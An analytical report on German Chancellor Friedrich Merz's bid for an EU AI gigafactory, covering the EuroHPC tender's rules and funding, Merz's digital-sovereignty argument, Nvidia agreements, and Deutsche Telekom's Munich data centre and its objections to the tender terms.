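# Friedrich Merz's push for AI gigafactories and large-scale computing in Germany

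## AI gigafactories and how the EU pays for them

Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor of Germany in May 2025. Karsten Wildberger heads his government's Federal Ministry for Digitalisation and Government Modernisation. The governing parties agreed in their coalition agreement to seek at least one "AI gigafactory" for Germany, according to the trade magazine cloudmagazin (2025). An AI gigafactory is a very large data centre for artificial intelligence. Private companies would build and run it, and the European Union and the host country would commit in advance to buying some of its computing time. None exists yet. The EU opened bidding for up to seven on 30 July 2026, and Germany is among the countries offering to host one.

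### Chips, megawatts and the two kinds of site

AI data centres train models and run them. In training, a model processes very large amounts of text, images or measurements and adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both require vast numbers of simple calculations that can run side by side, which suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images on screens. Most AI models now train and run on GPUs, and Nvidia is the main supplier. The industry calls this kind of processing capacity compute. In *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, a study on the website of Wildberger's ministry, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) expect leading countries to move more and more of their business and administrative processes to AI, and they consider such data centres the precondition for this.

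Operators give the size of a site in chips or megawatts. Chip counts are useful for comparing computing capacity only between sites that use the same kind of chip, because each generation is faster than the last. Megawatts measure the electrical power the equipment can draw. Planners can use that figure to estimate how much grid power and cooling a site will need, but it is a poor guide to computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt.

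The EU uses both measures. The buyer is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a Luxembourg-based body through which the EU and 38 participating states procure supercomputers. In the specifications for EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the unit is the "H100-equivalent", after an Nvidia GPU that came out in 2022. For chips outside its published list, EuroHPC JU works out the exchange rate with a formula. In each number format that a chip can handle, from 32-bit down to 4-bit, it scores

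P = 1 / ( 1/(I × BW/f) + 1/C )

where C is the number of operations per second the chip can sustain, BW the speed at which it reads its memory, I the number of operations per byte read, and f a fixed factor of 0.001. The slower of the two processes, calculating or reading, dominates the result. EuroHPC JU then adds up the scores with fixed weights, 60 per cent of which fall on the 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and divides by the H100's total of 501.08. A chip with twice that total counts as two. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents may therefore contain far fewer than 100,000 physical chips.

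The EU already has smaller sites called AI factories, which are public supercomputers that EuroHPC JU opens to AI developers, with free support for start-ups and small firms. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports 19 in 16 countries, and Table.Media's *New AI factories* (2025) reports that two are in Germany. The most powerful is the German supercomputer JUPITER, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many.

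AI gigafactories differ from AI factories in cost and funding as well as scale. By EuroHPC JU's figures, total investment in the AI factories is €2.6 billion, or a little under €140 million each, while a single gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion. At that price, EuroHPC JU wants industry to lead and put up most of the capital.

### From four sites to seven

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the first version of the scheme, InvestAI, at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. It aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories. Each would have around 100,000 latest-generation chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then under construction, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The fund would combine grants with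 equity, and EU budget money would absorb part of other investors' risk.

The plan then changed several times. Two months later the Commission was talking about five sites, which cloudmagazin put at €3–5 billion each, with up to 35 per cent from public funds. A non-binding call for interest closed on 20 June 2025 and drew 76 proposals for 60 locations in 16 member states. The Commission wrote in *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) that this was far more than it had expected. By November the planned split was 17 per cent from the Commission, 17 per cent from member states and 66 per cent from industry, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. EuroHPC JU also needed a legal mandate, which the member states gave it in a Council regulation in force since 20 January 2026. The EuroHPC JU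 FAQ gave the planned date for the tender as "February 2026 or later", and the tender was published on 30 July.

So the number of sites rose from four to as many as seven. The size of most of them fell. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, gave at least 100,000 chips for every site, but the tender demands that of only three. The other four need 75,000, and all seven may open with much less. The yardstick has also become easier to meet. In February 2025 the Commission meant 100,000 chips of the newest generation, whereas the tender's threshold is in units of a chip from 2022. (EuroHPC JU does expect bidders to install the newest hardware, but they will then need fewer pieces of it.)

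A target of €30 billion has replaced the €20 billion fund, with up to €10 billion to come from public money and at least €20 billion from private investment. The funding no longer includes grants or equity. EuroHPC JU at one stage planned to let bidders choose between an upfront contribution to their equipment and a guaranteed purchase of computing time, but the tender offers only the purchase. A consortium must therefore finance and build its site first, and the public side pays for computing time once the machines are running.

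### Two classes and two phases

EuroHPC JU has divided the tender into two funding classes, or "lots", one for medium-sized gigafactories and one for large ones. Each site grows in two phases.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum capacity in phase one (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity in phase two (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
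| Minimum power in phase two | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per project in phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per project in phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The first phase begins with a set-up period of at most 18 months from the signing of the contract, during which a consortium must install the minimum number of chips and pass a technical audit. Public payments start when the site is ready for operation and continue for five years. EuroHPC JU expects medium sites to have 15–30 megawatts in this phase and large ones 20–50, so a gigafactory could open with the electricity connection of a fairly ordinary data centre. Even at the phase-two minimum, all seven sites together would have 930 megawatts, so no single site has to come near the gigawatt that the name might suggest.

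In phase two, a consortium has up to 12 months to expand to full size. This period starts only when money from the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, becomes available. But bidders must submit a binding roadmap to the full 75,000 or 100,000 now, along with prices for the whole contract. They may build more than the minimum, but they get no more EU money for it.

In both phases, the EU's payments also may not exceed 17 per cent of the site's spending on computing equipment, which covers chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and the basic software. The consortium pays for the building, the general utilities and the running costs.

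### How EuroHPC JU picks the winners

Bidders can be consortia or companies that partners set up for the purpose. The lead partner, or "coordinator", must have its seat in the EU and be controlled by EU owners. Other members and suppliers may come from a long list of other countries, including the United States. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the winners.

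Bidders must first pass entry tests. The preliminary version that EuroHPC JU presented in June 2026 required an average yearly turnover above €200 million and recent experience of building and running an AI site of at least 5 megawatts. The 5-megawatt minimum is low, at a thirtieth of the power that a large gigafactory must eventually have.

Outside technical and financial experts score the remaining bids on technical quality, likely effect on the European AI industry and financial soundness. That score is combined with two others, one for the number of chips and the range of services, and one for the price per chip-hour offered to public users, to rank the bids. EuroHPC JU offers contracts from the top of each list down until the money runs out, and unsuccessful bids may go on a reserve list.

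EuroHPC JU tells governments not to discuss the content of bids with individual consortia, and says that they have no role in evaluation or selection. They are not fully separate from the process, however, because the Governing Board that makes the award decision consists largely of representatives of the participating states. Still, a chancellor has no formal means of choosing a German bid he favours.

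Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December for the large class and 4 February 2027 for the medium class. Award decisions should follow in early 2027 and construction in the same year, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). A consortium that signs in spring 2027 would have to open its first phase by autumn 2028.

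### What a host country has to pay

Eighteen member states, including Germany, have signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC JU, which makes them buyers of computing time alongside the EU. A state that wants to host a gigafactory has to choose one of the two classes and promise money for it. The promise could be provisional when the tender opened but had to become binding six weeks before the closing date. If no site in the country wins, the promise lapses, although the state may still buy computing time elsewhere.

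Germany chose the large class, as did Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Five countries are therefore competing for three places, with Portugal and Spain bidding together. Competition within Germany is likely to be just as hard, because several German companies prepared rival bids. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes up to seven gigafactories in at least seven member states, which leaves little room for two German winners.

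The EU's own share is easy to add up:

Phase one: 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

Phase two: 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

That gives a maximum of €5 billion, half of the €10 billion in public money that the Commission advertises. The other half comes from the member states, which must "at least match" the EU's contribution under the tender rules. In practice the match will be close to one for one, because EuroHPC JU scales back national pledges that exceed the EU's share, and a state that insists on paying more must comply with state aid rules. The official notice, reproduced by the tender portal Patterno (2026), gives the same €10 billion total, with €4 billion for the medium class (€1 billion per site) and €6 billion for the large class (€2 billion per site). The EU and the states each pay half of both amounts.

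Only the first €1 billion from the EU and the national money that matches it are firm so far, which is a fifth of the advertised €10 billion in public money. The EU's remaining €4 billion depends on a long-term budget that the member states have yet to agree on, as Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) pointed out on the day of the launch. EuroHPC JU also calls all amounts from 2028 onwards indicative.

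The 17 per cent limit makes the upper figures harder to reach than they look. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment. A site with a total cost of €5 billion, the top of EuroHPC JU's indicative range, could receive no more than €850 million, even if it spent the whole amount on equipment. Across all seven sites, €5 billion of EU money would require equipment worth more than €29 billion. The €10 billion is best read as a maximum that depends on private investors investing their full share.

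A medium-sized site would cost Germany €100 million in phase one and up to €400 million in phase two, for a maximum of €500 million. A large site, the kind Germany has signed up for, would cost €200 million in phase one and up to €800 million in phase two, for a maximum of €1 billion before value-added tax. Portugal's government approved up to €200 million for its first stage, which EuroHPC JU would double to €400 million, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

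Germany would pay its first €200 million over five years, or about €40 million a year, probably starting in 2028. In return, it would receive computing time, for which it would need to find users. The federal government appears to have recognised this early. In a written question, members of the Bundestag quoted the aim of a meeting on federal-state coordination as an internal commitment to steer the computing needs of both levels of government towards a German gigafactory. Before the meeting, officials had asked the states how many GPUs they would need.

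## Merz's case for building computing capacity in Germany

Merz wants at least one gigafactory in Germany because he thinks the country needs computing capacity for its independence as well as its growth. He has made the case piece by piece since June 2025, to industrialists, investors and other governments. This section combines those pieces into one argument and fills in the gaps.

AI is becoming a general-purpose technology that companies and public offices will need for much of their work. Countries that do not control it will depend on those that do, and a supplier nobody can replace can raise prices, change the terms or withdraw the service. Germany's industrial companies have valuable data and know-how, but these create value only in combination with capable AI models, which take a great deal of compute to develop and run. Germany therefore needs some of this compute at home, because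 if all of it is abroad and under foreign control, German firms will hand over their best data and know-how and remain mere customers.

Merz's stated aim is more modest than the word "sovereignty" suggests. On 2 November 2026 he said that Germany must avoid becoming "entirely dependent on third parties", according to *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). By that standard, a German data centre has to give the country something to fall back on, even if Germany still relies on some foreign suppliers.

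### How the argument developed

In June 2025, a month after taking office, Merz met Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. According to the government, as reported in heise's *Germany wants to lead in AI*, Nvidia promised hardware, software and expertise, and would invest with German partners in computing infrastructure for industry. Deutsche Telekom was to run the first site, which became the Industrial AI Cloud in Munich. Merz described the cooperation as a possible step towards digital sovereignty, so from the outset he counted a German site with American chips as a gain. The government also promised to be an "anchor customer" that would pool the computing needs of public bodies and give domestic providers a dependable first buyer.

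At a summit in Berlin in September, Merz explained why he no longer wanted to rely on the United States. He said that Germany depended far too much on American software and that Europe needed its own data centres. Reuters' *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US* (2025) also reports that he said the United States had changed fundamentally and that rules no longer held there.

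Merz made his clearest statement on gigafactories on 21 October 2025 in Heilbronn, at the ground-breaking for an AI innovation park called IPAI. The park covers about 30 hectares and will have data centres, test laboratories and workspace for 5,000 people. Around 80 partners had already joined, from large listed companies to small firms. Its backers are the Schwarz Group, the retail company that owns Lidl, the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, the city and the state of Baden-Württemberg. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Spatenstich für den Innovationspark Künstliche Intelligenz*, Merz (2025) argued that Germany has excellent basic research and a strong industrial base but does not yet connect the two well enough. He said that Germany wanted and needed at least one of the EU's gigafactories, because computing capacity is a precondition for developing and using advanced models. He thanked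 the Schwarz Group for registering its interest in Brussels and called this a key task of "strategic sovereignty".

A month later, on 18 November, Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. Merz now linked digital sovereignty to European values, security and defence as well as competitiveness, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. He was more guarded than Macron. Merz said Europe's digital path must lead to sovereignty "where achievable", and he did not want to exclude any supplier who keeps to the rules, whereas Macron wanted buyers to choose a European product wherever one exists. According to heise's *Sovereignty Summit*, Merz also said companies should ask who holds the "master key" to the digital products they have bought.

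By April 2026, Merz no longer considered computing capacity enough. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz bei einer Veranstaltung*, a speech to industrialists during a trade fair in Hannover, Merz (2026) said that large computing capacity and language models would not suffice for further growth, and that Germany and Europe needed "sovereign access" to every part of the chain, which for him includes chips, cloud services, models and data. He had also become more confident that Germany could still catch up in industrial AI, which he said he would not have believed a year or two earlier. He saw probably the greatest potential in the data of small and medium-sized companies, the *Mittelstand*, and said he was open to changing data protection law so that firms could use more of it. *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* (Edinger, 2026) reported that he promised during the fair to take industrial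 AI out of the EU's AI rules.

At the Invest in Germany Summit on 19 and 20 October 2026, Merz put growth first in making his case to investors. He asked Mittelstand companies to "open your doors for AI". On the second day he presented spending on defence, semiconductors and AI as a way to raise productivity and "economic sovereignty", in the words of Reuters' *Germany's Merz touts defence, AI and chip investment drive* (2026). He also repeated the goal of quadrupling AI computing capacity by 2030.

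Two weeks later, at the government's digital summit in Berlin, Merz called sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question". Stanciuc reports that he wanted Germany to build and run its own technology at every level, from chips to software. He conceded that this would take an enormous effort and named France and Canada as partners.

Within a year, Merz had gone from calling for sovereignty "where achievable" to calling for German technology at every level. Government practice moved in the other direction. Between the two speeches, the government signed an agreement with Nvidia. *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* (Leisegang 2026), a critical comment on the digital summit, describes a "double strategy" in which Germany uses the best American models as a bridge while it develops its own.

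### What Nvidia and the other investors promised

The economy and research ministries signed a joint declaration of intent with Nvidia on 19 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). The declaration covers "physical AI", meaning models that operate robots, machines and vehicles. Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI* quotes the parties as wanting to bring industrial AI "into widespread use" and build an industrial AI ecosystem in Europe. Their aims include open models specialised for industry, and the government wants smaller companies to benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026).

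The declaration of intent gives the ministries and Nvidia little to enforce against each other, since such declarations do not normally oblige anyone to deliver or pay. The economy ministry gave no further details, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*. On the terms reported so far, the ministries and Nvidia will work together on models, with no sum of money, number of chips or deadline. The reported terms do not include a data centre either, so the declaration does not bring a German gigafactory any closer.

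Nvidia separately made more concrete promises. It said it intends to invest in four German start-ups (Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace) as part of a commitment of nearly $10 billion for Europe, and it agreed to work with Siemens on AI-operated factories.

The summit brought more than €225 billion in investment pledges, according to the economy ministry. Stanciuc names Amazon and Nvidia among the companies behind the total but gives no breakdown by company, sector or year, so it is unclear how much would go into data centres. *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), a notice on deutschland.de, lists Boeing, Bayer and Lufthansa among the expected guests, so a good deal of the money would probably go elsewhere. Nvidia's $10 billion, worth about €9 billion, would make up only 4 per cent of the total even if the company spent all of it in Germany.

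Two larger figures circulated at the same time, both from Made for Germany, an initiative of about 150 companies and investors. The group put its members' planned investment at more than €850 billion by 2028, and it expects up to €4.1 trillion of potential investment in AI, energy and defence by 2035. Adding either figure to the €225 billion could count the same project more than once.

### Which claims have evidence behind them

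Merz gives little evidence for his claim about dependence. His September 2025 remark about the United States gives a reason for worry, but he cites no case in which a supplier cut off German users or threatened to. He could have used better evidence. In a survey by the industry association Bitkom, 89 per cent of German companies that import digital goods or services considered themselves dependent on them, and 57 per cent of companies could survive for a year at most without such imports. This shows that firms feel exposed. But Bitkom's *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025) covers everything from Chinese hardware to American cloud services, so it offers little evidence of how far a data centre in Germany would help them.

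Merz relies on an anecdote to argue that German industrial data is valuable. In Heilbronn he recalled that the head of Microsoft had told him in Davos that Germans did not know what a treasure they had in their mid-sized companies and their data. Microsoft sells cloud and AI services to such companies, so its head is not a neutral source. The claim is still plausible, since records of how machines run and fail are not freely available online. But the anecdote was about sharing and using data better, which companies can do on rented computers in other countries, such as Ireland, so it does not show that Germany needs its own computing capacity.

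Merz's argument is weakest where it moves from the undisputed point that advanced models need computing capacity to the claim that this capacity should be in Germany. This step assumes either that foreign suppliers may one day refuse service or that German firms will not entrust their most sensitive data to machines under foreign control. The first assumption leads back to the claim about dependence. The second would be easy to test by asking companies what they would pay for a German site, but Merz offers no figures on it.

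In Hannover he also said, without giving a source, that Germany is among the leading nations in applying AI, above all in industry. But Stanciuc reports that the Ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, found that Germany is not ready to benefit fully from the AI boom, because its high-tech sector is small, its digital public services are weak, skilled workers are scarce and many processes still run on paper. A gigafactory would not solve these problems, and if Ifo is right, they could leave it with too few customers.

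### Security, trust and the risks of AI

Merz rarely links compute to the dangers of AI. In Heilbronn he did not mention any. In Hannover he acknowledged that many people are sceptical and fear for their jobs, but said that AI is here anyway and Germans can decide how to use it responsibly. At the summit with Macron he treated security as a matter of safe data and reliable systems. He wanted to put data security ahead of data protection, and spoke of a state that can keep working in a crisis.

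Merz's emphasis changed on 2 November 2026, when he said that AI must follow human values and that he saw no reason for haste at any price, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Merz* (2026). He called AI policy social policy and asked who will in future be able to shape "the technological foundations of his own freedom". *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), by the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, quotes that line with approval. *Digitalgipfel* (2026), a report on FinanzNachrichten.de, records that Merz also spoke of "security and trust" on the day he announced more AI infrastructure and computing capacity. In the reported passages, he ties compute to independence and growth, and treats values as a matter of how people use AI. He does not argue there that German data centres would make AI safer, for instance by giving authorities machines on which to test powerful models.

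The rest of his government wanted to move faster. On the day of the speech, its AI task force said in a new report that Germany had at most 18 months to set its course, Leisegang writes. Wildberger told the summit that people who stress the risks belong to "Team No" and invited them to join his "Team Yes", according to Menhard's *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (2026).

### Sovereignty on American chips

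Critics object that a data centre filled with American chips, and partly financed by American firms, does not make Germany sovereign. How far they are right depends on the part of the data centre, and Merz's question about the master key is a useful one to ask about each part.

Computers housed in Germany are subject to German law. German authorities can enter the building, and no foreign government can have the computers moved.

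A foreign company such as Amazon could build a computing site in Germany and keep full control of it. The EU tender partly addresses this by requiring a lead partner under EU control. Under a similar arrangement between Telekom and Nvidia, Nvidia provides the technology, while Telekom is responsible for operations, sales and security.

Foreign governments' legal access to data depends more on who operates a data centre than on where it is. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data even if it is stored abroad, for example in an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt. Data at a site run by a purely European company is much better protected. American investment matters mainly where it brings control, since a fund with a minority stake would not normally have access to customers' data.

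The critics are right about chips. Nvidia designs its GPUs in California and has most of them manufactured in Taiwan, and the Commission's letters of intent for the gigafactories are with three American chipmakers. The US government has also shown that it is willing to limit chip exports to allies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports to most countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. Germany was among the exempt allies, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

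Owning foreign chips would leave Germany less exposed to a sudden cutoff than renting foreign compute. A cloud provider can close an account overnight, but chips already installed in Germany would keep working after an export ban. The ban would restrict replacements, expansion and, in time, software support. A gigafactory would therefore give Germany a few years to find another supplier, which would help if the aim is to avoid *entire* dependence. It would still fall short of the ambition that Merz announced in November 2026. *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026) sets a stricter definition of sovereignty, which the gigafactory would also fail to meet, because it includes the ability to develop key technologies as well as use them.

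A German site can run a German model, any other model whose files the operator is free to download and keep, or an American model under a licence that the model's owner can end. Building the site secures a place to run an independent model, but Germany would still need to have such a model.

In response to the objection, the Chancellery says that digital sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency, and that the aim is to make domestic suppliers strong enough to compete as equals. This definition is reasonable, since no country makes everything in the AI supply chain by itself, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise of German technology from hardware to software.

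Merz defends a double strategy for AI models. Germany is developing its own, he argues, but its companies need foreign ones to stay competitive until the German models are ready. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie replies that governments have followed this strategy for decades while dependence on American firms kept growing. Leisegang adds that Germany is spending a fraction of what American companies invest in AI. Neither criticism shows that German firms would be better off without the best models in the meantime. But reliance on foreign models will be temporary only if German models become good enough for customers to want and contracts let those customers switch.

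On chips, Merz points to the government's microelectronics strategy of October 2025 and to Germany's position as the EU's largest chip-making location, with 30 per cent of wafer capacity, but that capacity does not produce the GPUs used in AI data centres. Wildberger also plans to use chips from Sparxity, a start-up in Dresden, which the tender's conversion formula allows. But to equip even the first phase of a large gigafactory, Sparxity would have to deliver the equivalent of 40,000 H100s by about autumn 2028, at a price per chip-hour that keeps the bid competitive. A smaller order for public computing would be a more realistic start, and Germany will almost certainly buy American chips for the gigafactory itself.

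## The companies' conditions for investing

Companies would have to pay for most of the gigafactory Merz wants and find customers for any capacity the public sector does not buy. They say they will build where customers pay. Deutsche Telekom has already built an AI data centre in Munich on that basis. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, says his investors cannot finance a much larger one on the terms the EU now offers.

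### The Industrial AI Cloud

Telekom and Nvidia announced the Industrial AI Cloud in June 2025 and opened it in February 2026. Telekom converted an existing data centre in Munich's Tucherpark with Polarise, a Düsseldorf cloud provider, for about €1 billion. Telekom promised up to 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and around 50 per cent more AI computing capacity in Germany (Schindera, *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*). It built the site outside the EU scheme to serve companies that want to use AI now.

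The 10,000 chips in the first stage in Munich are of two kinds, Nvidia's B200 and the RTX 6000, a weaker server card. In the conversion table in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a B200 counts as 3.2 H100s and an RTX 6000 as 0.68. The first stage is therefore equivalent to between 6,800 and 32,000 H100s, depending on the mix. Even the upper figure is below the 40,000 that a large gigafactory must have when it opens.

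Most of the named users work in or for industry. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* lists Siemens, Daimler Truck, the chemical-park operator Currenta, the robotics companies Agile Robots and Wandelbots, the engineering software company PhysicsX and the legal AI company Noxtua. The developers of Soofi, a German language model, also train it there. Ferri Abolhassan, the head of Telekom's IT subsidiary T-Systems, says Daimler Truck now needs less than a day instead of seven to test new vehicle functions. Robot makers can train their machines in simulated surroundings, and Telekom also advertised the site for virtual crash tests and digital copies of whole factories.

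On 9 November 2026 Abolhassan said that the site was sold out. Telekom is spending almost €250 million more to double the number of high-performance chips and bring the site to 20 megawatts. It did not say how many chips it would add or when they would arrive. Doubling the chips costs a quarter as much as the first stage, so much of the first billion probably paid for other things, such as converting the building.

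Reports differ on how quickly the first stage filled. Rhein-Zeitung's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* (2026) describes it as full shortly after opening. But *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026), a stock-market report, put utilisation at just over 60 per cent in September, seven months after the opening. Telekom may have found the remaining customers in the autumn, or it may count reserved capacity as sold.

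Abolhassan said money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone who offers them asks whether Telekom can fill the site and earn the money back. He called this sales work. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the Bavarian premier, Markus Söder, praised the Munich site as an investment without state money.

### One German bid becomes several

Telekom first pursued a gigafactory with the software company SAP, Siemens, the cloud provider Ionos and the Schwarz Group. The five could not agree on a joint proposal before the EU's call for interest closed on 20 June 2025. According to heise online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now*, citing the business newspaper Handelsblatt, one likely reason was that Telekom and Schwarz both wanted to lead. The location was also disputed. Schwarz proposed Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, where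 it was building a data centre, while the premiers of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia each suggested their own state.

The business model was unclear too. The industry expected a gigafactory to cost at least €6 billion, more than the EU's estimate at the time. Christian Temath of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS advised the companies to start with fewer than 100,000 chips, to limit the initial cost of hardware that would be obsolete within a few years.

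EuroHPC JU has since adopted a phased approach of this kind. Its rules could also partly resolve the dispute over location, because partners may spread a large gigafactory over several German sites as long as one of them reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. But the EU buys its computing time only from the largest site, so the partners would still have to decide where to build it.

Telekom and Schwarz later discussed a joint bid again, but when the tender opened in the summer of 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) still described Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's IT division, as competitors. Elektronikpraxis' *EU startet KI-Gigafactories* (2026) also named Ionos, whose partner is the construction company Hochtief. Polarise (2026), Telekom's partner in Munich, announced in August that it intended to bid in a consortium.

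Bavaria has promoted the Blue Swan project since June 2025, and its backers want to build it in Schweinfurt. According to heise online's *Bavaria and Vienna apply as locations for EU-funded AI gigafactories*, the consortium includes the property company Investa, and Bavaria's science minister said at the time that many future users had signed letters of intent. Such letters are weak evidence of demand because they do not normally oblige anyone to buy.

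The Commission moved the closing date from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is in itself only weak evidence of low interest, because companies often submit bids of this size in the last few days. No official explanation for this first extension is known. A second extension gave medium-sized projects until 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU said member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. It also told all bidders, including any who had already finished, to submit again through new links.

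The second extension did not help Germany, whose deadline in the large class remained 3 December. No public source confirms or rules out that a German consortium bid by then. A German company that missed the deadline could still join a medium-sized project, but the site would probably have to be in a country that chose that class. Agence Europe lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland.

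Three and a half weeks before the deadline, Telekom had still not decided whether to invest. Höttges said on 9 November that he would most like to build in Bavaria but that many issues remained open. He said Germany absolutely needed at least one gigafactory. Telekom did not necessarily need one itself, he said, but wanted one for Germany, provided the company could make money with it.

### Höttges's objection to the tender

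Höttges said he was somewhat disappointed by the tender. According to Bernhard, he said the EU had originally planned for 30 to 35 per cent utilisation, but this referred only to the computing part, so operators could reach 10 to 15 per cent at most. He also objected that operators would have to hold 60 per cent of their capacity for the public sector, which would leave them with high costs for idle machines. He said location and electricity were not the limiting factors.

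The specifications do contain a 60 per cent figure for the large class, but it means something different. Sixty per cent of the computing time that the EU and the member states buy in the first contract must come as machines with development tools, mainly for researchers and AI developers. The other 40 per cent must come as ready-made AI services, which suit public offices and smaller companies. This rule divides up the public purchase, whatever its size, and reserves none of the remaining capacity. Höttges may have misread it, or he may have meant a condition elsewhere in the tender documents, such as the model contract that bidders must accept.

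Another rule comes closer to what he described. When a public buyer has an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large model, the operator should try to provide the necessary chips in one block and give the job priority. A buyer that used 60 per cent of the chips for a sixth of the year would pay for only 10 per cent of the annual chip-hours, yet the operator would have to displace other customers. But EuroHPC JU asks for this only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement, so operators do not have to keep chips idle for such jobs.

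The figure of 10 to 15 per cent makes more sense as the share of capacity that public buyers guarantee to pay for. Höttges's starting point of 30 to 35 per cent is close to the maximum public share of equipment costs, which is 34 per cent, split equally between the EU and the host country. In draft slides presented in 2025, EuroHPC JU had offered grants of up to 35 per cent of those costs. But public funding equal to 34 per cent of equipment costs would buy less than 34 per cent of the computing time, because the price of an hour also has to cover the building, electricity, staff and profit.

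A rough calculation for the first phase of a large gigafactory gives a similar result to his. The EU and Germany would together pay €400 million over five years. In one of its sample calculations, EuroHPC JU prices a chip that appears to match the H100 at €2.00 an hour with development tools and €2.80 with ready-made services. With the 60/40 split, the average is €2.32.

Chip-hours bought: €400 million / €2.32 ≈ 172 million

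Chip-hours available: 40,000 × 8,760 × 5 ≈ 1,752 million

Public share: 172 / 1,752 ≈ 10 per cent

At €1.50 per hour, the share would be about 15 per cent. The sample prices are only illustrative, but on this reading Höttges's range is about right. Even if Germany and the EU later paid the full €2 billion and spent all of it on computing time at a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents over five years, the share would be only about 20 per cent at the same average price.

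His claim that operators can achieve no more than this is weaker, because they can sell the remaining capacity to other customers. Even if a rule reserved 60 per cent for public users, operators could still sell the other 40 per cent. With the 10 to 15 per cent from public buyers, utilisation could reach 50 to 55 per cent.

There is no known reply from the Commission to Höttges. In the specifications, EuroHPC JU writes that the advance purchase gives operators "significant financial security" and that it expects favourable prices in return. A guarantee for a tenth of the capacity reduces the risk, but investors must still judge whether customers will buy the other nine-tenths. If investors are unconvinced, the bid fails, because EuroHPC JU eliminates any bid that scores fewer than 15 out of 25 points for its financing commitments.

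### What an empty chip costs

An operator pays for its chips whether or not anyone uses them, so the paying customers have to cover the cost of the idle ones. The Munich figures can illustrate how quickly this adds up. Suppose that an operator invests €1 billion in a site with 10,000 chips, wants the money back after five years and can offer every chip around the clock. Leaving out electricity, staff, interest and profit, the price it needs per paid chip-hour is

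price = €1 billion / (10,000 × 8,760 × 5 × u) ≈ €2.28 / u

where u is utilisation, the share of those hours that customers pay for.

| Utilisation | Price needed per paid chip-hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | €2.28 |
| 80% | €2.85 |
| 60% | €3.81 |
| 35% | €6.52 |
| 15% | €15.22 |
| 10% | €22.83 |

At 60 per cent utilisation, the level reported for Munich in September, the operator must charge two-thirds more per hour than at a full site. At 15 per cent it must charge almost seven times as much, and few customers would pay that when they could rent a comparable chip elsewhere for far less. If Höttges really expected a gigafactory to run at 10 to 15 per cent, he would be right that nobody could finance it.

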